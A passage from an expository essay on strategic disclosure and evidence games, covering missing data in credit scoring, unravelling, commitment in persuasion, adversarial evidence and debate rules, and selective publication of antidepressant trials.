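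The scores of the separate rules confirm that the difficulty comes from people who really lack information. When no values were missing, these rules rejected any form with a blank, so they scored the same 86.1% in Australia with honest and strategic applicants. When just 10% of values were missing, they scored 82.7% with honest applicants and 54.3% with strategic ones.

The results are harder to interpret when the data keep their original proportions of good and bad cases. Accepting everybody is right about 93% of the time in the Polish data, and hardly any method beats that. A real lender would also want to weight the two kinds of error differently, since a default usually costs it more than a lost customer.

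### Applicants outside the simulation

In these tests, a computer chose what each applicant withheld by working out their best response to each rule. Real people may not know the rule or may have other reasons for leaving a field blank. Some evidence suggests that they do respond to rules. *Test-Optional Admissions* (Dessein, Frankel and Kartik, 2023) cites a study by McManus, Howell and Hurwitz of American students who applied to college in 2021–22. The students withheld low test scores, and their choices also depended on how selective the college was and on what it said about missing scores.

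Dessein and colleagues treat the score that a college fills in for students who don't submit one as part of its admission policy. In their model, a student submits a score only if it is higher than the one the college would fill in, so a college that fills in a low enough score will receive everyone's. Many colleges instead promise not to penalise students who submit nothing. If they do this by filling in the score they would expect from the rest of the application, they are using the fill-in method again, and they can end up worse off than if they had required scores.

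Loan applicants who withhold data may not be the riskier ones. *Open Banking and Customer Data Sharing*, a study of Germany's largest online consumer lender, finds that riskier borrowers were more willing to share their bank data, and that sharing raised their chance of approval and lowered their interest rate. The gain in approval was largest for people with low credit scores, who perhaps most needed other evidence in their favour. A lender who treated every blank as a sign of high risk would misjudge these applicants.

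Blanking fields at random is another simplification. Real gaps are often related to an applicant's circumstances. Recent immigrants, for example, may have no credit history. The experiments can't show how the methods perform in such cases.

They also don't show what happens when the past records already contain strategic blanks, since both 2021 papers assume honest training data. Suppose the lender in the first example has used the fill-in rule for a year. Its records now contain 40 blanks, from 18 borrowers who repaid and 22 who defaulted. If the lender took every blank to mean no credit history, it would conclude that people without one are bad risks, although three in four of them repay. Krishnaswamy and colleagues leave open how to learn from such records. Later theoretical work has relaxed other assumptions. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement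 & Causality* (2025) describes work in which the decision maker doesn't know how much applicants value acceptance, but still has some unmanipulated data.

The rule can also change who applies. In *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (2024), job candidates apply only if their chance of being hired justifies the possible cost of a test. The firm therefore needs a classifier that is accurate for the people who apply when it is in use, and past applicants may not be representative of them.

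*Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024) improves the estimate of how many records a lender needs if it also considers rules that applicants will game. When the lender knows who can pass for whom, the number grows with d · log K, where d is again the VC dimension of the rules and K is the largest number of types any one applicant can pass for. Someone with 20 completed fields can pass for about a million other types, but the base-2 logarithm of a million is only about 20. Gaming therefore multiplies the number of records needed by at most roughly the number of fields, even where D is infinite, as long as the lender uses a simple family of rules.

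Other recent papers study how much applicants should know about the rule. In most of them, applicants change their features at a cost, as in Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues' *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), where the decision maker reveals just enough to help qualified applicants pass. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026), she chooses which rule to use and publishes a set of possible rules. But Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, find that hiding the current rule can make her decisions worse when applicants respond to an average of past rules. When applicants withhold data instead of changing it, a truthful rule makes secrecy unnecessary, and they don't need to know its details as long as they believe that completing a field can't hurt them.

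*I Prefer not to Say* (2022) objects to rules of this kind. If leaving a field blank can never help, the lender has to treat a blank as the worst possible answer. This pressures people to hand over supposedly optional data, and the paper argues that a lender who wants this should openly make the field mandatory. But a mandatory field would shut out people who have nothing to enter, whereas a truthful rule can still accept them based on other fields. Krishnaswamy and colleagues concede that their methods may hurt people with more missing data and consider this partly unavoidable, because accepting an empty form means accepting everyone.

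## A decision maker who cannot bind herself to a rule

So far, the decision maker has announced her rule first and kept to it. Many decision makers can't promise that. A review board gets new members, and even the old ones may want to make an exception when they see a promising file. Suppose instead that she reads the report first, infers what she can about the system from it, and accepts if she expects to gain. Developers know this and choose their reports accordingly. In an equilibrium of this game, she is right about which types send each report, and neither she nor any developer could do better by acting differently.

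It seems that a decision maker who cannot bind herself to a rule must lose something. Under her best rule in the five-type example, she turns away developers who show a single pass, including some in P, the most valuable group. But she will be tempted to accept them only if enough of the single passes come from good systems, which depends on what the other developers show.

### Silence as bad news

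Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, argued that a sceptical buyer learns everything even without a rule, because sellers don't want her to take their silence for bad news.

Suppose every developer has a certified score from 1 to 5, all five scores are equally common, and a buyer pays a price equal to the score she expects. A developer can show its score or withhold it.

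1. If everybody kept quiet, the buyer would pay the average of 3, so developers with a 4 or a 5 would rather show their scores.
2. Silence then comes from developers with a 1, 2 or 3 and is worth 2, so those with a 3 show their scores too.
3. Silence is now worth 1.5, so developers with a 2 disclose.
4. Only developers with a 1 have no reason to disclose, and the buyer knows what their silence means.

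Economists call this process unravelling. It stops early if some developers have no score to disclose. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) traces this point to Dye (1985) and to Jung and Kwon (1988). Suppose that half of all developers never took the test and that the systems in this half are worth 3 on average. If developers with a 1 or a 2 also keep quiet, the average system from a silent developer is worth 2.57. That is more than those with a 1 or a 2 would get by disclosing, but less than a developer with a 3 would get, so nobody gains by switching and the process ends.

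If only one developer in ten had no score, the decision maker would value a system with no reported score at 1.71, and only developers with a score of 1 would withhold it. *Evidence and Skepticism in Verifiable Disclosure Games* (Rappoport, 2025) studies this effect in general. The more evidence a decision maker expects a developer to have, the less favourably she interprets an incomplete report.

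Unravelling also depends on the buyer paying more for every extra point. If she can only accept or reject, and she accepts developers who stay silent, a developer with a 5 gains nothing by disclosing it.

### Two equilibria in the five-type example

In one equilibrium of the five-type example, PP shows both of its passes. A single pass then comes from either P or PF with its fail hidden, and accepting both groups would give the decision maker 6 − 7 = −1. She therefore rejects a single pass, accepts two, and gets 4, which is the most she could get by committing to a rule.

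In another equilibrium, PP shows only one of its passes. A single pass now comes from PP, P or PF, which are worth 3 together, so she accepts it. PP has no reason to show its second pass, because it is accepted with one. She gets 3 instead of 4. Even if only a quarter of PP developers leave out a pass, a single pass is worth 1 + 6 − 7 = 0, and she has no reason to reject it.

Every equilibrium of the example gives her one of these two values. If she could commit, she would announce that a single pass is not enough, and PP would show both passes. Without commitment, she gets 4 only if PP has some other reason to show its full file.

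*Evidence Games*, by Hart and colleagues, supplies such a reason by assuming that developers slightly prefer the truth, so a developer shows all its evidence when hiding some would serve it equally well. PP would be accepted with either one pass or two, so it shows both. Only P and PF then show a single pass, so the decision maker rejects systems that show just one, and the second equilibrium disappears.

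PF complicates this argument. In the first equilibrium she rejects PF whatever it shows, so if it also told the truth when indifferent, it would always show its fail. A single pass would then come only from P, and she would accept it, which would give PF a reason to hide its fail again. To avoid this circle, suppose that developers get a small bonus for telling the whole truth, worth as much to them as a 1% chance of acceptance. In one equilibrium, PF then hides its fail six times out of seven, and she accepts a single pass 1% of the time. Her expected loss from accepting PF equals her expected gain from accepting P, so she is indifferent between accepting and rejecting a single pass. PF is indifferent too, because the bonus for showing its fail is worth as much as the 1% chance of acceptance it gets by hiding it. As the bonus shrinks, her chance of accepting a single pass falls toward zero,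 and her value stays at 4.

Hart and colleagues prove that with this preference for truth the decision maker gets exactly what the best committed rule would give her. They need a transitive imitation relation, and every type must want as high a reward as possible. The decision maker's payoff must also have a single peak. That is, for any mix of types, she does better as the reward approaches some best level and worse as it moves away. (Their decision maker chooses a reward on a scale, such as a salary, so a type like PF usually earns more by hiding and the circle doesn't arise.)

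The earlier grading example shows why transitivity matters. Favourable settings raise a measured grade by one, and the decision maker gets 8 if she accepts only a measured 3. This is an equilibrium without commitment, because developers of grade 2 systems use favourable settings and only bad systems would show a 2. But in another equilibrium, developers of grade 2 systems use ordinary settings, developers of grade 1 systems use favourable ones, and she accepts a measured 2 because the two groups together are worth 6 − 4 = 2. She then gets only 4. A preference for truth doesn't rule out this equilibrium, because developers of grade 2 systems already tell the truth in it.

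Others have since used the same assumption. According to *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026), Gao relies on it to show that his results for very large data sets also describe the limit of finite ones.

### When the best rule needs no promise

Glazer and Rubinstein proved in their 2006 paper that an equilibrium like the first one exists whatever statements each type can make. In that equilibrium, the decision maker follows the best rule she could have committed to, even though nothing binds her to it.

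When the imitation relation is transitive, we can construct this equilibrium from the maximum flow in the network. The flow pairs good types with their imitators, so it also describes what developers report. Every good type shows its complete file. Each bad type copies good types in proportion to the flow it receives from them and shows its own file the rest of the time.

- If the rule rejects a good type, the flow uses up all of that type's value. The bad types that copy its file do exactly as much damage as the good type is worth, so the decision maker loses nothing by rejecting the file.
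- If the rule accepts a bad type, the flow uses up all of that type's damage. It always copies good types that the rule also accepts, and the damage never exceeds the value of the type it copies. She therefore has no reason to reject those files.

In the five-type example, six units flow from P to PF, and PF does damage of seven. PF therefore hides its fail six times out of seven, as it did with the small bonus for honesty.

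The same is true of their earlier model, from *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), in which the listener checks one part of the speaker's claim. Even if her best rule picks that part at random, there is an equilibrium in which she follows it without having promised to. In the earlier example with room for only one result, a coin toss decided whether a developer that claimed two passes had to prove the one on test A or the one on test B. The decision maker would follow this rule without being bound to it, because she wants to accept the developers who comply, who are worth 4 + 3 − 3.5 = 3.5, and reject those who don't, who are worth 3 − 3.5 − 5 − 2 = −7.5. If P and PF are as likely to have passed A as B, she doesn't mind which test she asks about and can let the coin decide.

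*Credibility and Determinism in a Game of Persuasion* (Sher, 2011) extends the result to more than two outcomes. As Hoefer and colleagues explain, his condition is that the decision maker's utility is a concave function of the developer's. This is the condition under which she doesn't need lotteries, stated in terms of gains instead of losses. The first example with restricted approval meets it. If P and PF both show a single pass, she loses 6 by rejecting them, 3 by granting restricted approval and 7 by granting full approval. She therefore chooses restricted approval even when she isn't bound to a rule, and the best committed rule requires the same choice.

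In *Mechanisms with Evidence*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019) study a decision maker who faces several developers at once, for instance when she has one contract to award. They find that she still doesn't need commitment if the developers' types are independent, her payoff is a sum with a separate term for each developer, and each developer's evidence satisfies Bull and Watson's normality condition, as it does when developers can hand over complete files.

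### Finding an equilibrium

Computing an equilibrium is easier than computing the best rule. Hoefer and colleagues compute one by solving a series of maximum-flow problems. After each one, they determine what happens in part of the network, remove that part and repeat the calculation on the rest. The number of rounds is at most the number of types or the number of possible reports, whichever is smaller.

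However, this method may not find the best equilibrium for the decision maker. That equilibrium is as good for her as the best rule she could commit to, so finding it must be NP-hard too.

The worst equilibrium can be only half as good as the best, measured by the share of decisions the decision maker gets right. Suppose that half of all systems are good, and that their developers hold a certificate that no bad system can have. If she accepts systems whose developers show nothing, developers of good systems have no reason to show the certificate. Equal numbers of good and bad systems then arrive without evidence, so accepting them is as good as rejecting them, and she is right half the time. If she had insisted on the certificate, she would always have been right. The ratio cannot fall below one half, because she can always ignore the evidence and be right at least half the time.

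A developer that could bind itself would often gain much more. Hoefer and colleagues find no upper limit on the factor by which this could raise its chance of acceptance above the equilibrium level. In general, the developer's best promise is even harder to compute than the decision maker's. But if every type can choose to show nothing, as in the five-type example, the developer's best promise becomes easy to compute, while the decision maker's remains hard.

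### When a promise pays

The decision maker does need commitment if her best rule includes a decision that she would regret. In the earlier supervision example, she loses 5 if she gives PF restricted approval, and her best rule is to toss a coin to decide whether PF gets full approval or none, for an expected loss of 5.5. But once a developer in PF has shown its fail, she knows that the system is bad and will want to reject it without tossing the coin. The developer therefore shows only its pass, so that she can't distinguish it from a developer in P. She loses 6 if she rejects both groups and 7 if she grants either kind of approval, so she rejects them. Being able to commit to the coin toss would therefore reduce her expected loss by 0.5. Sher's condition fails here because her loss from PF is larger under restricted approval than under a coin toss between full approval and rejection.

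Commitment can be worth much more if the decision maker's rule affects the quality of the systems that developers build. Preusser (2022), in *Costly Evidence and the Value of Commitment*, notes that the results against commitment take the distribution of types as given. In his model, the agent hears the rule, chooses the distribution, and then either proves the resulting type or shows nothing.

For example, suppose a system will have a value between 0 and 100, and the decision maker's payoff from accepting it is that value minus 50. The developer can take any gamble with an average value of 40, using negligible resources. If the decision maker cannot commit to a rule, she accepts whenever the value is at least 50. The developer's best gamble is an 80% chance of exactly 50, which she accepts, and a 20% chance of 0. She gains nothing either way. If she can commit to a higher threshold, the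 developer has to reach a higher value to have its system accepted.

| Lowest value she accepts | Developer's best gamble | Chance of acceptance | Her average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 or 0 | 80% | 0 |
| 80 | 80 or 0 | 50% | 15 |
| 100 | 100 or 0 | 40% | 20 |

The result in the first row is typical. Preusser shows that, under fairly weak conditions, a decision maker who cannot commit to a rule does no better than if she had never consulted the agent. The reason is much the same as in the story of the prosecutor and the judge, where the prosecutor designed an investigation that just met the judge's threshold.

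If riskier gambles cost more, a high bar may discourage the developer from trying at all. Preusser's optimal rule therefore has two cut-offs. The decision maker accepts every result above the higher one, which lies above the value at which she would break even. She rejects everything between the two. Below the lower cut-off, she accepts with some fixed probability, which can be zero. The chance of acceptance after a terrible result compensates a developer whose gamble has failed, without rewarding one that played safe and built a middling system. Preusser admits that accepting terrible results would be unrealistic for a judge, who would have to convict some defendants who are probably innocent.

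Preusser reports that Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman found conditions in 2021 under which commitment has no value even though agents' efforts influence what evidence they will have. In that model, these efforts change what an agent can prove about his type but not the type itself.

The models so far also assume that the sender cares only about the decision. The sender in *Communicating with Anecdotes* wants to inform the receiver as well as influence her. Both players want the receiver's action to follow the facts, but the sender prefers it shifted by a fixed amount. For instance, a politician and an investor might agree that investment should be higher when the economy is growing, but the politician always prefers somewhat more investment than the investor. The sender has many true but noisy observations and passes on exactly one.

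Here it is the sender who benefits from being able to commit. Without commitment, he is tempted to choose an observation that favours his side. The receiver knows this and corrects for the average bias, so he doesn't shift her action on average. But extreme observations are less precise, which hurts them both. Haghtalab and colleagues show that a small difference in preferences can be enough to make him choose extreme observations. If he can commit, he sends the most representative observation, however much their preferences differ.

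The loss of precision can be large. Suppose the sender knows the truth and has fifty observations with normally distributed noise. The observation closest to the truth is typically off by about 0.035 standard deviations of the noise. If he always sends the highest observation and the receiver corrects for the average bias, her remaining error is about 0.46 standard deviations, roughly thirteen times as large. When the noise has fat tails, the receiver may prefer a poorly informed sender who shares her preferences to an expert who doesn't.

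### When she doesn't know what evidence exists

A decision maker who can commit to a rule may still not know what evidence the sender could produce. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (Bergemann, Gan and Li, 2026) looks for a rule that works reasonably well whatever that evidence is. The sender chooses how to evaluate the cases and can't hide the results. He shares the decision maker's goals but also has a bias of unknown size and direction towards certain actions. In the paper's main example, a chief executive must decide how many employees to dismiss in a division whose manager designs the performance reviews. The manager wants the company to do well, but he may also want a large team or a small one.

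If the decision maker knew which reviews the manager could carry out, she could demand the best one and threaten him with the outcome he likes least. If she is wrong about what he can do, she may have to act on the threat for no good reason. Deciding each case on its merits is also risky, because the manager can then influence the number of dismissals by designing uninformative reviews. In the worst case, she loses the entire value of full information.

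Bergemann and colleagues prove that her best protection is a quota. For example, she might announce that she will dismiss 10% of the division regardless of the reviews. The manager can no longer influence the number, so his bias stops mattering, and he designs the reviews that best identify whom to dismiss.

Suppose that half of a large set of systems are good and that an evaluator chooses how to test them. If the decision maker decides case by case, an evaluator with a strong bias towards acceptance may run no informative tests. The decision maker is right 50% of the time, even if a complete test would have made her right every time. If a quota requires her to accept exactly half of the systems, the evaluator would run the complete test. The quota does worst when the only available test passes 71% of the systems, including all the good ones. She would be right 79% of the time if she accepted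 every system that passed, but the quota makes her reject some of them, which lowers this to 71%. The quota therefore reduces her accuracy by at most about 9 percentage points, while deciding case by case can reduce it by 50.

A quota wouldn't work as well on the developers in the rest of this problem. They care only about acceptance, so a developer with a fixed number of places has no reason to give them to its best systems. The decision maker also has to keep her promise, and in the example with the 71% test, she will want to exceed the quota as soon as she sees the results.

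### Are people sceptical enough?

All these equilibria assume that the decision maker correctly works out who sends each report. In the five-type example, she rejects a single pass only if she believes that PF hides its fail at least six times out of seven. If PF always hides it but she believes it does so only five times out of seven, she values a single pass at 1 when it is really worth −1. She then accepts it and gets 3 instead of 4.

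Laboratory experiments suggest that people make this kind of mistake. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports on a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, so unravelling remained incomplete.

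The experiment by Farina and colleagues mentioned earlier shows how far people fall short when someone else selects the evidence they see. The subjects were 414 students at Columbia and New York University. An urn was red or yellow with equal probability. The sender saw its colour and the letters on some balls drawn from it.

| Urn | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
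| Yellow | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

The sender could show the receiver one ball or up to three, depending on the treatment. The receiver then stated how likely the urn was to be red. Receivers earned more on average for accurate answers, and senders earned more the higher the answer was. Each student played 30 rounds in the same role with changing partners and learned after each round what the sender had seen. The results below come from the last 15 rounds.

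When the sender had one ball and showed an A, receivers put the probability of a red urn at 0.82 on average, which matches the value implied by the urns' contents, 45/(45 + 10). When the sender could choose from fifty balls, the average fell to 0.64. If every sender had shown the best ball, the correct probability would have been about 0.50, because even a yellow urn produces at least one A in fifty draws 99% of the time.

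Some senders did not show the best ball, so receivers had some reason to answer above 0.50. Farina and colleagues therefore calculated how far receivers should have lowered their answers, given what senders did. The table compares messages of the same average quality and gives the falls in answers relative to the treatments in which senders could show all their balls.

| Balls shown, at most | Balls available | Actual fall in the answer | Fall that was justified |
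|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 19 points | 29 points |
| 1 | 50 | 17 | 26 |
| 3 | 10 | 25 | 31 |
| 3 | 50 | 28 | 43 |

Receivers adjusted in the right direction, but in three of the four cases they went only about two thirds as far as they should have. Their mistakes about missing balls and selected balls were about equally large, but those about selected balls did more damage overall because selection was much more common. These mistakes strengthen the case for fixing a rule in advance, even where a promise adds nothing in theory. Regulators may do worse than the students, since few regulators learn afterwards what a developer left out.

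The senders' behaviour partly supports Hart and colleagues' assumption about truthfulness. In the treatment with fifty balls and three slots, 17% of senders avoided misleading the receiver. They showed their best balls when the urn was red but not when it was yellow. They earned 51 points per round on average, against 65 for the 71% who roughly followed the theory. People who give up money to avoid deceiving others would presumably also tell the truth when it costs them nothing. Largely because of senders like these, the messages were more informative than the theory predicts. With fifty balls and one slot, the correlation between the colour of the urn and the best possible answer was 0.38, compared with a predicted 0.06.

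But many other senders showed no preference for telling the truth. When they had one ball and could show it, they did so only 66% of the time. Completely honest senders would have shown it every time, and even senders who hid every D would have shown it 78% of the time. Hiding a poor ball is sensible if receivers judge senders who show nothing too generously.

More detailed reports don't necessarily make people more careful. In the experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders had either one or two attributes to disclose. Senders with two disclosed more unfavourable information because they expected receivers to become suspicious if they showed only one, but the receivers did not become more suspicious.

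## Two sides that each choose their evidence

Receivers in the experiments trusted senders too much when evidence was missing. Their trust would do little harm if somebody with the opposite interest showed them what the sender left out. Courts rely on this when they hear both parties, and a regulator could let a critic present evidence against a developer's system.

Suppose that in the five-type example an opponent wants the system rejected. The opponent sees the developer's whole file and may show any result in it. The decision maker accepts every system for which she sees a pass and no fail. She accepts PP and P. PF's developer shows its pass, but the opponent shows its fail, so she rejects PF. F and N have no pass to show, so she rejects them too. She gets 4 + 6 = 10, as much as if she had read every file herself. Without the opponent, she could get no more than 4.

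She also needs to know much less with the opponent present, because she can take the evidence at face value. Without the opponent, she had to know that PF does more damage than P is worth and suspect that a single pass came from PF to get 4.

### What each side must know and prove

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examine the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They find that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is sophisticated and knows which facts matter and what the parties want. If she is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is generally not enough, though it can make up for what she lacks if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed or if she is trying to advance the parties' welfare. In other settings, she needs both competition and scepticism.

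Rivals are not always opposed in this sense. Two developers may compete for the same contract when both their systems fail a safety test the buyer has never heard of. Each may prefer not to mention the test, because the buyer would then ask that developer about its own result.

In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) model a decision maker who receives messages in sequence from several informed speakers and knows very little about their preferences or strategies. If she knows only that their preferences over her decision conflict, she needs surprisingly little proof to reach the right conclusion, because some speaker always has an incentive to correct a mistake.

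In the five-type example, the decision maker's best value fell to 3 when developers could show at most one result. If the opponent can also show one result, the decision maker gets the full 10, because a pass from the developer and a fail from the opponent are enough to decide every case. The developer still has to prove that it has a pass. If the decision maker accepted developers on their word, N could claim to have passed, and the opponent couldn't disprove it because N's file is empty. The opponent also has to know about any hidden fail and be able to produce it.

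### Two economists and a politician

Often both sides have plenty of true evidence, and no single document settles the matter. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) study how to choose between two courses of action when a debater argues for each. The true state of the world determines which arguments each debater can make. The decision maker commits to a rule that gives, for every pair of arguments, the probability that each side wins. The debaters then choose their arguments at the same time, and both care only about winning. The best rule minimises the decision maker's expected loss from choosing the wrong side.

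In the paper's main example, a politician wants to know whether past minimum wage increases more often came with higher or lower productivity. She can't study every case, so she asks two economists, one on each side, for four cases each that support their view. She checks all eight, and an economist who submits a case that doesn't support him loses. She knows of 200 historical periods, such as Japan from 1960 to 1980, and believes that 40 of them included an increase. She believes 32 of those 40 support one side and 8 the other, but she doesn't know which side has the 32.

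Both economists can find four good cases, so she learns nothing when they do. But the one with 32 cases can put together 35,960 different sets of four, while the one with eight can put together only 70. She can test who has more choice by adding an irrelevant criterion, such as a preference for countries with seven letters in their names. The head of department did something similar when she asked for a vowel in a particular place.

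A more thorough version is to rank all possible submissions from both economists at random, publish the ranking, and decide for whoever submits the higher-ranked set. Each economist then does best by submitting his own highest-ranked set, whatever the other does. The two have 36,030 sets available between them, each equally likely to rank highest. Only 70 of these belong to the wrong economist, so he wins about 0.2% of the time.

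If she had asked each economist for one case, the wrong economist would have won 8 times out of 40 (20%). Asking each for four makes the difference in evidence matter far more, and she still has only eight cases to check. The rule is less reliable when the evidence is more evenly divided.

| Cases on each side | Possible sets of four | Chance that the wrong side wins |
|---|---|---|
| 32 and 8 | 35,960 and 70 | 0.2% |
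| 24 and 16 | 10,626 and 1,820 | 15% |
| 21 and 19 | 5,985 and 3,876 | 39% |

If the economists know each other's cases, as experts in the same field might, she can do better still.

1. She marks each possible submission with a probability of about 0.45%. On average, this marks 162 of the sets available to the economist with more evidence and 0.3 of those available to the other.
2. For every pair of marked sets, one from each side, she tosses a coin in advance and publishes which of the two would win.
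3. A marked set always beats an unmarked one. If neither economist submits a marked set, another coin toss decides.

About 73% of the time, the economist with less evidence has no marked set. If he has one or two, his opponent almost certainly has a marked set that beats them. Heckett and Conitzer calculate that the economist who is right wins at least 99.99% of the time. He needs to know what his opponent could submit, though, to tell which of his own marked sets is safe.

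The politician would have to rank or mark about 130 million possible submissions. A formula that turns each submission into a random-looking number could replace the list, but the paper does not establish how well debaters would respond to a rule in this compressed form. Heckett and Conitzer see their results as part of research on AI safety via debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a human picks the winner.

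### What a computer can find

The politician can't simply ask the economists for all their evidence and look for a truthful rule. There is room for only four cases, so an economist with 32 can't prove it, and one with eight could also claim to have 32. The revelation principle fails here because imitation isn't transitive. One economist may share four cases with a second, and the second may share another four with a third, while the first and third have none in common.

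Heckett and Conitzer analyse three versions of the problem. In the general version, the debaters know each other's available arguments. The second adds the assumption that each debater is equally likely to be the one who should win, as with the economists. In the third, each debater sees only his own arguments.

A computer can quickly calculate how often a given rule goes wrong in any of the three. In the first two, for instance, each possible state of the world gives a game in which one debater's gain is the other's loss, which linear programming can solve. But finding the best rule is hard in all three. Even deciding whether some rule always picks the right side is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but a computer can quickly check any proposed rule.

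The proof uses a variant of the earlier puzzle with statements and clauses. The question is now whether all the clauses can hold at once.

- For each statement, there is a state of the world in which the first debater should win. He can argue either that the statement is true or that it is false.
- For each clause, there is a state in which the second debater should win by pointing to one of the clause's statements. The first debater can then give those statements only the labels that would make the clause fail.

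A rule that always picks the right side has to favour one label for each statement, and those labels solve the puzzle.

The decision maker may also need lotteries, which she never needed when judging a single developer's system. In one of the paper's examples, where the arguments beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors, a rule with lotteries is wrong 5% of the time, while every rule without them is wrong at least 5.6% of the time. The earlier argument that lotteries are unnecessary relied on a developer's best report being the same whichever fixed rule she drew, but a debater's best argument depends on what his opponent is likely to say.

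With the random ranking, she doesn't have to search for the best rule. If the right side has r times as many arguments as the wrong side, the ranking gives the wrong answer with probability 1/(r + 1). When debaters can't see each other's arguments, in some cases no rule can get the probability of error below 1/(2r). When they can see each other's arguments, the lowest possible probability of error falls faster than any power of 1/r as r grows.

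Giving the right side more arguments can make the decision worse. Suppose the wrong side holds one argument, either rock, paper or scissors, and the right side holds only the one that beats it. A rule that picks the winner of the usual game is then always correct. If the right side holds all three, it can no longer infer from its own arguments which one the other side holds, and every rule is wrong at least one time in six.

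### An audience that ignores selection

The politician's rule accounts for the fact that both economists select their evidence. Cao and Sun consider an audience that ignores this selection and averages the studies it sees as if they had been chosen at random. The decision is a number, such as the estimated effect of a policy. One advocate wants it higher and the other lower, and each decides which studies from its own pool to release. An organiser can't force anyone to release a study, but she decides in advance how much prominence each side gets.

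Suppose the true value is 5, and every study in either side's pool finds 9 with probability 1/5 or 4 with probability 4/5. The organiser gives both sides equal prominence and divides each side's prominence evenly among the studies in its pool. If an advocate withholds a study, that study's share goes unused. One advocate releases only 9s, which make up a fifth of the pool, and the other releases only 4s, which make up four fifths. The audience therefore sees 20% 9s and 80% 4s, for an average of 5. If the advocates could transfer the unused prominence to the studies they release, 9s and 4s would carry equal weight and the average would be 6.5.

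Adding a study above the current average raises the average, so the advocate who wants a higher average releases every study above it, and the other advocate releases every study below it. Cao and Sun prove that every equilibrium leads to the same average. When the pools come from the same distribution, deviations above the true mean balance those below it, however skewed the distribution is, so equal prominence makes the average correct.

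The exact result requires large pools of studies in which no single study has much weight. The studies must be right on average before anyone selects them, and any fixed opinion the audience starts with must have almost no influence. In the basic model, the advocates see each other's results, but under some further assumptions each advocate needs to see only their own.

Equal prominence fails when one side's studies are more widely scattered, because that side has more extreme results to release. In one example, the true value is either 4 or 6. If it is 4, the upward advocate's studies are 2.25 times as spread out as the downward advocate's, and if it is 6, the downward advocate's are more spread out by the same factor. With equal prominence, the audience arrives at 4.3 when the true value is 4 and 5.7 when it is 6. The upward advocate should get about 31% of the prominence if the value is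 4 and 69% if it is 6, but the organiser has to choose the split before she knows the value.

Even when the average is right, it is less precise than it would be with full disclosure. If the studies' results are spread evenly over an interval centered on the true value, selection raises the variance of the decision by 25%.

### A weaker opponent

The opponent in the five-type example knew everything in the developer's file. Suppose instead that it discovers PF's failed test only with probability q. If the decision maker accepts every pass that the opponent doesn't answer with a fail, she gets

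4 + 6 − 7(1 − q) = 3 + 7q.

This beats the 4 she gets by demanding two passes as long as q is above 1/7, so even an opponent that finds one hidden fail in five is useful. An opponent with no access to unreported tests has a q of zero. If she takes its silence as reassurance, she gets 3, which is less than she would get by ignoring it and demanding two passes.

An opponent without access to the file can sometimes run its own tests, as some outside evaluators of AI systems do. In the earlier reliability example, with pass rates of 99% and 50%, an opponent that runs the system five times finds at least one fail in 97% of bad systems and only 5% of good ones. With fifty runs it also finds one in about 40% of good systems, and with 500 runs in 99%. A hand-picked fail is then as uninformative as a hand-picked pass, so the decision maker has to know or limit the opponent's number of runs too.

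Having less evidence is a serious handicap under the politician's rule, which treats the side with more evidence as right. A developer who has run most of the tests may hold 32 favourable results against a critic's 8 even if the system is bad. The ranking would then favour the developer 99.8% of the time. Cao and Sun's scheme is less affected because the organiser can give a small pool as much total prominence as a large one. If she instead gave every study equal prominence, and the upward advocate had four times as many studies, the average in the example with nines and fours would rise from 5 to 6.5.

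Skill also matters. Heckett and Conitzer assume that both debaters make the best use of their evidence. Suppose the economist with 32 cases submits four at random without studying the ranking, while his opponent picks the best of his 70 sets. The wrong side then wins 70 times out of 71. If the economist instead submits the best of 1,000 of his 35,960 sets, the wrong side wins about 6.5% of the time. He therefore needs to search many more sets than his opponent does, though not all of them.

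A critic may also put in less effort because it has less to gain. Kusterer and Wambach (2019) study two opposed parties who must spend effort to find evidence, where one values winning more than the other. They find that restricting the kinds of evidence the parties may investigate can increase their total searching and balance it more evenly between them, which can improve the outcome. A regulator could apply this by limiting a dispute to a few agreed safety questions, but she would then learn nothing about faults outside them.

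## Drug trials: a developer who also chooses which tests to run

An opponent is useful only if it can find what the developer has hidden, and drug regulators can legally require companies to disclose it. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug must register its trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), state in advance how it will analyse them, and submit the results with the raw data. Doctors mostly read about the same trials in medical journals, which don't receive or print everything. Researchers have compared the two records to measure how much selection changes the evidence.

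Drug companies also decide which trials to run and how large to make them, which most of the developers discussed so far could not do. An approval rule therefore affects which evidence exists and which companies apply.

### One set of trials, two records

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared FDA reviews with journal articles for 12 antidepressants. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

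| FDA's judgement | Trials | In journals, same conclusion | In journals as positive, against the FDA's judgement | Not in journals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared positive. The FDA considered only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive.

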